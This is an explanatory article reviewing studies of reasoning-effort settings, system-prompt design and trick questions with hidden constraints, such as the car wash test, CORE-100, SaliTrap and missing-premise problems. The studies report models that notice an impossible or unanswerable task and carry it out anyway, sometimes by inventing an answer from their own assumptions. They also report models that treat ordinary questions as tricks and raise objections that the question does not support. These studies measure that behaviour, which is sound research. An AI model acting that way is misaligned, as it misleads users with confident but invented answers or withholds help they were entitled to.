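Developers can ask for brevity in a system prompt, but they can also use settings, and OpenAI provides two for its GPT-5 models. The verbosity setting can be low, medium (the default) or high, and it influences how detailed the answer is without imposing a hard limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes "low" as terse, with minimal prose. The reasoning effort setting affects how much the model reasons before it answers, and OpenAI says that lowering it can give faster responses and use fewer reasoning tokens.

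A developer can combine high effort with low verbosity. The model may then reason for thousands of tokens about the riddle of the 17 sheep and reply "Nine". With low effort and high verbosity, it could answer almost at once and then explain the riddle at length. The longer reply would look more thoughtful to a user who can't see the reasoning.

Anthropic says its effort setting controls how many tokens Claude spends on a response, which lets developers trade thoroughness against token use. Users of the Claude app can also change the setting. Anthropic recommends the low and medium levels for routine tasks and describes high as the best overall balance of quality and speed. The "extra high" level is for long coding and agent tasks. Higher levels take longer and use up a subscriber's allowance faster, so some subscribers may choose a lower level and see different answers from others using the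 same app and model.

Higher effort can also make the visible answer longer. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model at high effort sometimes explains causes at too much length, structures its reports too heavily and surveys options it won't take. The suggested remedy is a short instruction to be brief, so developers can keep the extra reasoning without getting a long reply.

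Effort levels don't share a common scale across models. An unofficial summary of the same guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 at lower effort beats the older Opus 4.8 at extra-high effort on most tasks. A higher setting can improve a model's answers without making it as good as a more capable model at a lower setting.

This guidance gives the direction of the change, but not how much accuracy each effort level adds on a particular task. Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often levelled off or fell as reasoning got longer, but they compared separately trained versions of small models, so their results may not apply to the effort levels of a large commercial model. Developers can measure the effect on their own task by running the same questions at every level and recording accuracy, reasoning tokens and visible answer length separately.

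### A ten-line prompt and one trick question

System prompts can change whether an answer is right as well as how long it is. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 one question with a hidden constraint, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo's main prompt, about ten lines long, cast the model as an expert adviser and told it to use STAR (situation, task, action, result), a method for preparing job interview answers. The model had to describe the situation, state what the user needed to accomplish, choose an action and give its outcome. Other versions of the prompt included details about the user, such as that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. Jo ran each version 20 times.

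| Prompt | Recommended driving | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0 of 20 | 4.6 seconds |
| Adviser role | 0 of 20 | 7.6 seconds |
| Role and user details | 6 of 20 | 8.8 seconds |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 7.9 seconds |
| Role, STAR and user details | 19 of 20 | 9.1 seconds |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 | 8.3 seconds |

The adviser role alone made the model write longer answers and take over 60% more time, but every answer was still wrong. With STAR, the model took only slightly longer than with the role alone and was right 85% of the time. The content of the answers therefore seems to have mattered more than their length.

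Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. In all 17 correct runs, the model made the car the subject of the task, for example by writing that the car had to get to the car wash. In the three wrong runs, it described the task as getting the person there. A language model chooses each new token based on the text so far, so "drive" becomes much more likely once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash. The user details contained the relevant facts, but the model didn't have to use them before it chose.

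STAR produced 17 correct answers and the user details produced 6, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The smaller differences are less certain. Jo credits the user details with adding 10 points to STAR's score and the further background with adding 5, but these gains amount to two more correct answers and one more. STAR's 85% score is also imprecise, since 17 correct answers in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

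When the model answered wrongly, Jo also asked it how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model almost always corrected itself without STAR, but did so in only two of three cases with it. Jo attributes this to the difficulty of contradicting a structured argument, though three cases are too few to establish that.

### The same method in a longer prompt

InterviewMate, a coaching system that suggests answers during live job interviews, sometimes recommended walking when Jo asked it the car wash question, even though its system prompt already included STAR. The second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), therefore compared the ten-line prompt with InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, this time on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

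The longer prompt gave the model the role of a job candidate with a work history. It set a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers, repeated several rules about exact numbers, and included the instruction to "lead with specifics". Jo tried it with two candidate profiles.

| Prompt | Recommended driving | Mentioned that the car must be there | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lines with STAR | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
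| Product prompt, candidate for OpenAI | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Product prompt, candidate for Anthropic | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Jo then repeated the test with the ten-line prompt 100 times, and the model was right every time. The same method scored 0% or 30% in the longer prompt, although that prompt contained a stronger hint, because its description of the task step also asked for "the goal or constraint".

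Jo's explanation is that the product prompt made the model state its answer before reasoning. In one manual test, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." The model then worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. It can still lead to a correction later in the reply, but by then a job candidate reading the suggestions live might already have said "walk".

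That reply illustrates the explanation well, but it came from a separate test with a different profile and a distance of 50 metres. The scored runs fit the explanation less well. With the product prompt, the model failed to recommend driving in 34 of the 40 runs, and it mentioned the need for the car in only five of those 34. If the usual problem were good reasoning that came too late, the model should have mentioned that need more often. In most runs, it seems never to have done so, although Jo's program may have missed some unusual wordings.

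Other parts of the prompt could explain this. A limit of 30 to 60 words leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Playing a job candidate may have led the model to treat the question as a test of personality or judgement. The full instruction, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", can also mean "give concrete details", which doesn't require putting the conclusion first. The two profiles had the same instructions but gave significantly different results, so the surrounding content matters too. Jo suggests that many instructions compete for the model's attention, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of whether the answer comes before or after the reasoning.

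The most direct test would remove only the instruction to lead with specifics from the prompt. Jo didn't run this test or try prompts of intermediate length. Sonnet 4.6 also wasn't run without a system prompt, so the newer model might have answered some or all of the 100 questions correctly without STAR. Both studies used a single question and models from one company. Jo also didn't include a matching question for which walking is right, so STAR could have just made the model more likely to recommend driving.

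Even so, 100 correct answers with one prompt and none in 20 with another is a large change for a single model. It also shows a risk of adding instructions over time. Jo reports that InterviewMate's prompt grew through additions that were each reasonable. Anthropic, by contrast, has shortened its coding agent's prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, staff member Tariq Shihipar said the company's newest class of models does better with a smaller prompt, and that examples tend to limit what these models produce.

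### When asking for brevity raises accuracy

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that large models' accuracy rose by 26 points on a set of problems when the prompt asked for short answers. This contrasts with InterviewMate, where the short word limit may have helped to cause the mistakes.

Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests and found 115 problems (7.7%) on which small models beat large ones. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and four larger ones, with 32 to 405 billion. Each model answered with an ordinary prompt, a brief prompt and an answer-only prompt. For mathematics, the brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words with only the essential steps. For multiple-choice questions, it asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation.

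With the ordinary prompt, the large models got 40.2% right and the small ones 84.4%. The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy to 66.5% and lowered the small models' by 3.1 points. It also cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78. Answer-only prompts cut it further, to 57 tokens, but accuracy fell in both groups, which suggests that some of the reasoning had been useful.

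The results varied by test. In the table below, a positive number means that the small models were ahead.

| Test | Problems selected | Gap with ordinary prompt | Gap with brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13 | +13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | +27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | +71.4 | +18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | +56.0 | +21.6 |
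| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | +23.5 | +24.3 |

On some problems, large models may write too much and introduce errors as they elaborate, as Hakim concludes, but the study's design exaggerates the effect. Hakim chose problems that large models had done badly on. Any new wording changes some answers, and because most of the large models' answers started out wrong, most changes couldn't lower their scores. The small models started at 84%, so their scores had more room to drop. Hakim didn't test a prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rewording. Hakim also chose the four larger models partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking, and so treats the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

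The scoring may have helped the brief prompts too. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt didn't ask for a letter, while the brief one did. A program looked for the letter and marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find one, so a large model that gave the right answer in a paragraph could have lost the point. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But the 115 selected problems are the ones on which large models scored unusually badly, so reading errors could be more common there.

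BoolQ is the exception in the table. Hakim suggests that its questions need longer reasoning because the model has to connect several sentences of a passage. A simpler explanation may be that the brief prompt asked for more text than the ordinary one. The ordinary prompt told models to answer only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt also asked them why, so there is no reason to expect an improvement from brevity.

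GSM8K gives better evidence for Hakim's view, because neither of its prompts specified an answer format. But it contributed only 13 problems. The study also didn't try the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where they might have lowered accuracy. If they had no effect there, a gain of 26 points on 7.7% of the problems would raise the overall score by about two points.

### Cutting padding without cutting the reasoning

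Hakim's and Jo's results are compatible if brevity helps when it removes padding but hurts when it removes a step the model needs. To work out 17 × 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the sum is 408, in well under 50 words. An instruction to be brief might remove a second and third check, each of which is another chance to make a mistake. An answer-only instruction also removes 340 and 68, so the model has to produce 408 directly. This fits Hakim's finding that brief solutions did better than bare answers.

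The car wash question needs only one short step. "The car has to be there, so drive" is eight words and would easily fit InterviewMate's limit. The model has to write that step, and should do so before it chooses. Jo's ten-line prompt made sure it did. InterviewMate's prompt also had an instruction to write the step, but surrounded it with a word limit and other demands, and the step didn't appear in most runs.

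These results may not carry over to models that reason before they write the visible answer. Jo set a sampling option that, according to the paper, turns off extended thinking in Sonnet 4.6. Hakim's seven models were chat or base models without a separate reasoning phase. In both experiments, the models could therefore reason only in the visible answer, so limiting the answer also limited the reasoning. A model with reasoning tokens can find the constraint first and then give a one-line reply.

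Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 relies on this order. It suggests the instruction "lead with the outcome", which sounds much like the one Jo blames for InterviewMate's mistakes. But this instruction applies to the first sentence the model writes after finishing its work, when stating the conclusion early can no longer cut the reasoning short.

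## Trick questions with an unstated condition

Jo tested one model on one question with different prompts around it. Other researchers have put the same question to different models, and the answers differ just as much. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a February 15, 2026 post on Mastodon, a social network. A user writes "I want to wash my car", adds that "the car wash is 50 meters away" and asks "Should I walk or drive?" All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

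### One question, 53 models

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that connects developers to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no system prompt and default settings. Only 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
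|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok 4.1 with reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5 gave different answers when asked repeatedly, while each person answered only once, so the 71.5% shows that people disagreed with one another, not how reliable any one person is.

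General capability did not predict the result well. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model, was right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. IBM scientist Chris Hay says in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. This explanation fits Grok 4.1, which gave eight correct answers with reasoning and none without, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Differences in default settings may explain some of the other gaps.

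Some models also chose "drive" for bad reasons. In the first test, Perplexity's Sonar argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake, recommending walking after mentioning that an automatic wash might require driving the car in.

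The original question is now a weak test, because models may have learned the answer. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, says "it's been learned" from Reddit. In a later poll by Opper, one model supported its vote by citing the models that had passed the published test. GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten runs, voted for driving in Opper's *I want to wash my car*. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, where the car wash was a five-minute walk away, GPT-5.4 still recommended walking. These are single votes, so they show little about how often either model is right.

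New versions of the question avoid some of this problem. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short trick questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The models averaged 40% accuracy in this question's category, which tied for the hardest. Translating all 100 questions into Chinese lowered average accuracy by only 2.6 points, so the mistakes don't depend on English wording.

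### Asking each question with and without the condition

A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it recommends driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Li and colleagues tell these apart by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car. The answer should then change to "walk" if the model reasons about the car, but will stay "drive" if it has a fixed preference for driving.

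The team built a test called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of this kind. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp. A couch is too heavy to carry but a lamp isn't, so the better choice reverses. Each question offers an easy option, which an obvious cue such as a short distance makes attractive, and a cautious option, which respects the hidden condition. Selectivity measures how far the model's choice changes when the condition disappears:

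S = P(cautious option when the condition applies) − P(cautious option when it doesn't)

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses the cautious option scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every ordinary hidden-constraint question right.

The team tested ten models in July 2026, with seven answers to each question, an empty system prompt and default reasoning settings. A program read each choice of A or B, so no judge had to interpret the answers. Four of the models compare with the human raters as follows:

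| | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks fourth in selectivity, though an ordinary test would rank it first because it never missed a condition that applied. It also chose the cautious option in about 18% of answers where the condition was absent, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the condition applied but chose the cautious option 31% of the time when it was absent, for a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model more selective than the raters.

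The raters' score is probably too high because the team removed the questions on which people disagreed most. It kept a pair only if at least four of the five people who judged each version agreed on the answer. This selection could partly explain the small gap between the raters and Claude Opus 4.6, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap between the raters and GPT-5.4.

A short calculation shows how much an ordinary test flatters a model. Paired accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions, which equals (1 + S) / 2. The difference between ordinary and paired accuracy is then

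ordinary − paired = ½ × (share of absent conditions applied − share of real conditions missed)

For GPT-5.4, this difference is ½ × (0.306 − 0.084) = 0.111. Its accuracy falls from 91.6% on questions with the condition to 80.5% on the pairs. All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated their performance by between 4 and 11 points.

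### Missing a condition or applying one that is absent

A model that applies an absent condition is wrongly treating the question as a trick. The ten models did this in 12% to 39% of their answers to questions without the condition, compared with 10% for the raters.

Two models can be equally prone to overthinking but differ in how often they miss the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B each usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 pairs. GPT-OSS-120B also missed the condition in another 14 pairs, usually choosing the easy option in both versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 did this in none.

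The errors also depend on the kind of condition. Li and colleagues divide the conditions into five types. The averages for all ten models are:

| Type of condition | Example | Missed when it applies | Applied when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 27% | 19% |
| The method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 8% | 21% |
| Something needed first isn't true | Driving on a flat tire | 0.5% | 22% |
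| The place doesn't offer the service | Tire repair at a gas station | 0.4% | 21% |
| A step or opening time gets in the way | A store that is closed | 0.3% | 28% |

Misplaced suspicion was about equally common across the five types, but the conditions that models missed were mostly like the one in the car wash question. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 47% of its answers to questions of this type, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. There were only 16 such pairs, but in a broader set of questions from the same team, this type was also the hardest for 12 of 14 models.

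Assuming a condition that the question doesn't contain resembles overthinking, but CORE-100 doesn't show that long reasoning causes this mistake, because Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning. A model could instead make it because its training rewarded careful recommendations or included many questions that did contain a catch.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), by three members of the team, did report a link with reasoning, using data from May 2026. With thinking switched on, four models' accuracy fell to 22% or less on questions without the condition. But the result was about the same with a budget of 256 reasoning tokens as with 16,384, so longer reasoning didn't make the problem noticeably worse.

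The grading may also have exaggerated the drop, because a language model judged the answers. In that study, asking DeepSeek-R1 to think step by step lowered its accuracy on questions without the condition by 57 points. In CORE-100, where a program read the choices, the same kind of instruction lowered it by about one point. Li and colleagues show how a judge can create such an effect. They removed the hidden condition from questions but still gave it to the judge, which then marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the judge wasn't given the condition, it made no mistakes.

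In *BrainBench*, Tang found that extended thinking raised overall accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell in some categories, and Tang suggests that the extra reasoning led the models to abandon correct answers. The biggest drop was 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics, but each category has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question, yet it also gives a total of 300 answers per model, which would mean three runs. In that case, the drop amounts to four answers out of 15. *BrainBench* also has no matching questions without the trap, so it can't measure how often models suspect a trap where there is none.

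### How far would a model walk to wash a car?

If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, the distance wouldn't matter. Li and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They calculated a score for each question:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score indicates a preference for walking. The team varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance and change little.

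None of the models behaved this way. As the distance grew, the score for the car wash fell in much the same way as the score for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, δ:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car had some effect, but 4.9 still means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking. The model still favoured walking when the car wash was a kilometre away. It first favoured driving at two kilometres for the car wash and at five for the coffee shop.

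GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that recommended driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, scoring 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the small shift caused by needing the car took the score below zero. It therefore didn't need to reason better about the car than the other models to answer correctly.

The same model answered correctly in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different wording. Opper's test also included a field for reasoning, while the distance test measured the model's preference before it could write any. That preference may change once the model starts to write.

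Other cues also mislead models. On 19 scenarios that each had a strong, medium and weak version of the same cue, average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened. But in a test that varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price. So the hidden condition can outweigh the cue, even in models that fail the car wash question.

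### Twelve attempts to fix the problem with a prompt

Li and colleagues next tried three instructions on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources.

Only one of the 12 combinations gave a reliable improvement after correction for multiple tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.041, from an already high 0.843. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. When GPT-5.4 listed the necessary conditions, it did no better at noticing real ones, and its rate of applying absent ones rose by about five points.

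A prompt can increase misplaced suspicion. A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek-R1 noticed real conditions about as often as before, so an ordinary trick-question test would have found almost no change. But it applied conditions that weren't there 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

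Such a test can even make a harmful prompt look useful. On the team's broader set of 500 questions, listing the conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. That gain came entirely from questions without a hidden condition. On the questions with one, which the prompt was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

These results don't contradict Jo's finding that a structured prompt got one model to answer the car wash question correctly. The four models here were different from Jo's, and two of them almost never missed a condition, so they had little room to improve. Each instruction was also tested in only one wording.

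Stating the missing fact helped more, at least when the model had overlooked it. On questions where the condition applied, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher with a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" than with an irrelevant clause of similar length. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points, so both models could use the condition once it was stated.

### Noticing an impossible task and doing it anyway

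CORE-100 always offers a sensible option, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests requests for something that can't work. Its SaliTrap benchmark contains 1,145 such requests, along with prices, distances and times that invite a calculation.

In one trick question, a user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. The sand would run out through the bottom. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results came out the day before yesterday. A good answer points out the problem and doesn't go on to plan the task.

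The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, in 8.8%. In many of the failures, the model recognised the problem early but carried out the request anyway. A judge model counted these answers separately, and the last column below shows them as a share of all answers in which the model recognised the problem early, including those that avoided the trap.

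| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied | Share of early noticers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early in about 71% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 68%, but Claude avoided the trap twice as often because it usually declined the task after noticing. Wu and colleagues give a higher compliance figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, but this overstates how often noticing led to compliance because it excludes answers in which the model noticed the problem and correctly refused.

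Models may make these mistakes less often in ordinary use, because the team selected requests that caused failures. It tried each candidate on one of four strong models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1), kept the ones that produced a failure, and rewrote many that were too easy. All four were also among the 12 models in the final test, which may have lowered their scores compared with the others. Up to five requests could come from the same scenario, so there were fewer independent situations than the number of requests suggests.

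The grading was also strict. A reply failed if it warned the user about the funnel and then calculated the trips, though some users might want both. It also failed if the model noticed the problem only after starting the calculation. The judge read any reasoning the model exposed, so a model could fail for a false start that the judge would not have seen if the reasoning had been hidden.

The team also checked whether the models knew the relevant facts. It took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, removed the task, and asked only whether the underlying statement was possible. The models gave an acceptable answer in 90% to 97% of cases. They had already noticed the problem in these cases, so the high rates are less surprising than they seem, and they don't show that models also know the relevant fact when they never mention it.

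Prompting looked more effective on SaliTrap than on CORE-100. Telling models to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task raised avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But SaliTrap has no matching feasible requests, so a prompt that also made a model object to sensible requests would score just as well. Some of the gains may therefore come from models becoming more suspicious of requests in general.

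### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro leads one test and does badly on the other

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the ten models on CORE-100, but came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap. The four models that took both tests came out in almost the opposite order:

| Model | Selectivity on CORE-100 | Trap avoided on SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.843 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 44.5% |
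| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 41.2% |

One reason is that CORE-100 lists the right answer as option A or B, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas SaliTrap asks for open advice without mentioning that the plan may be impossible. The model has to raise that possibility itself while working through about six numbers on average.

Answering correctly in SaliTrap also requires declining to do what the user asked, whereas both options in CORE-100 are ways of helping the user. A strong tendency to complete tasks can therefore lower a model's score substantially on SaliTrap without lowering it on CORE-100.

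DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem early but complied anyway in 33% of cases, noticed it late in about 9%, and never noticed it in about 42%. As a rough estimate from the published rates, if it had declined every task whose problem it noticed early, it would have avoided about 48% of the traps, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. Complying after noticing early therefore explains much of its low score, but not all of it. DeepSeek-R1 did this in only 16% of cases, so most of its failures have another explanation.

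The gap between the tests suggests that training models to comply may matter. If most example answers complete the user's request, and judges prefer answers that do, a model could learn to finish a task even after finding a reason not to. If one company trains its model to question requests more often than another does, the two models could spot the same problems but act on them differently, as GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did.

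Neither study isolates this cause. Both compared finished models from different companies, and their tests differ in difficulty, grading and language (the SaliTrap requests were originally in Chinese). Neither includes a model released since September 2026, so newer models may behave differently. A more direct test would give both sets of questions, along with feasible versions of the impossible tasks, to an open model before and after preference training. If the model complied more often after training but still noticed at least as many problems, that would be much better evidence that the training was responsible.

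## Unanswerable and very easy questions

On SaliTrap, many models identified a task as impossible and carried it out anyway. Missing-premise questions, which are often school mathematics problems with a number left out, produce much the same failure with simpler material. The missing number can't be calculated, so the best reply is a short request for it. Very easy questions also need only a short reply, because most models can answer them at once. Long reasoning adds little in either case, which makes its drawbacks easier to measure.

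### Questions with a missing fact

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues made questions unanswerable in three ways. They generated 50 formulas with at least one undefined variable, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" They swapped the final questions of 300 simple word problems so that, for example, a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils. They also removed a needed fact from 582 problems in GSM8K and from 58 competition problems. In one GSM8K problem, the model has to find the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50, but the discount is missing.

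The team tested five ordinary assistants and seven reasoning models, all from early 2025 or before. GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each answer and judged whether the model had declined, meaning that it had pointed out the missing information. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, missing fact | Declined when a fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
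| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a question was missing a fact, the ordinary assistants wrote about as much as they otherwise did, or less, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Most reasoning models also declined to answer less often than the ordinary assistants. However, o1 declined more often than any of the ordinary assistants, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at recognizing these questions. The ordinary assistants still answered about half of them as if nothing were missing.

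### Noticing the gap and carrying on

In its reasoning about Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 noted early on that the question gave no discount. It then used more tokens to consider a standard discount of 25%, sales tax, an earlier question that might have stated the discount, and a trick in which the two prices were the same. In between, it reread the question and again found no mention of a discount. It ended with a price based on its own assumption.

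Another model, S1.1, had to find the value of ((γ)) + Ξ. It soon wrote that the symbols had no defined meaning, but then raised the possibility of a trick question and counted the letters in "gamma". More than 67 paragraphs later, it treated the symbols as Greek numerals and answered 63.

Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each step of the reasoning for doubt about whether the question could be answered. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt on 95.5% of the GSM8K questions, on average at about the second step, but declined to answer only 16.5% of them. Its reasoning contained "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per incomplete question and about four times per complete one. The steps in S1.1's reasoning resembled one another more closely when a fact was missing, which suggests that much of its extra text was repetition.

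The judge was somewhat unstable, so the team ran it three times on each case. The judge also counted any hint that the answer depended on an unstated condition, so a passing "maybe I'm missing something" could count. The rates therefore show that the models had usually raised the right doubt by the second step, but not that they had firmly concluded the question was unanswerable.

### Four models that seem to share a base

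Four of the models form a natural experiment because they appear to share the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. This is clear from the names of the ordinary assistant and the DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. S1.1 and QwQ are the same size and are generally understood to have the same base, though Fan and colleagues don't state it.

| | Formulas: tokens | Formulas: declined | Swapped questions: tokens | Swapped questions: declined |
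|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 285 | 44% | 128 | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 12,911 | 42% | 921 | 88.3% |
| S1.1 | 5,284 | 18% | 3,358 | 57.0% |
| QwQ | 7,937 | 0% | 3,487 | 56.3% |

If the four do share a base, these gaps must come from post-training. The distillation used 45 times as many tokens on the formulas as the ordinary assistant but declined almost equally often. The two rates, 44% and 42%, differ by one question out of 50. A model can therefore learn to reason at length without becoming much less likely to decline.

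The comparison can't show which part of post-training matters. The distilled model and S1.1 learned from written-out reasoning, while QwQ's developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in their developers, training questions and amount of training. QwQ's 0% could come from its training method or from training problems that all had answers.

The formula results also need caution. The judge counted a formula with variables as an answer, so a model that left ln(a + b) unchanged was marked as failing to decline. The open models also chose the most probable token every time, which can trap a reasoning model in repetition. A few endless loops could account for much of the 12,911-token average. The model with that average wrote the least of the three reasoning models on the swapped questions.

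### Can overthinking spread through example answers?

Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning without enough pressure on length created the habit and that distillation then passed it on. To test whether distillation can do this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the formula questions. Before this training, the model wrote about as much for incomplete GSM8K questions as for complete ones. Afterwards it wrote much more for both, with the longest answers for the incomplete ones, and it declined to answer less often.

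Fifty examples were enough to change how a model handled a different kind of question. But the examples themselves showed the fault being tested. They were long answers to unanswerable questions, of which DeepSeek-R1 had declined only 6%. A developer who distils a reasoning model would mostly use its answers to problems that can be solved. Training a second copy on 50 of those answers would show whether ordinary reasoning examples also teach the habit.

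### A cleaner test of reinforcement learning

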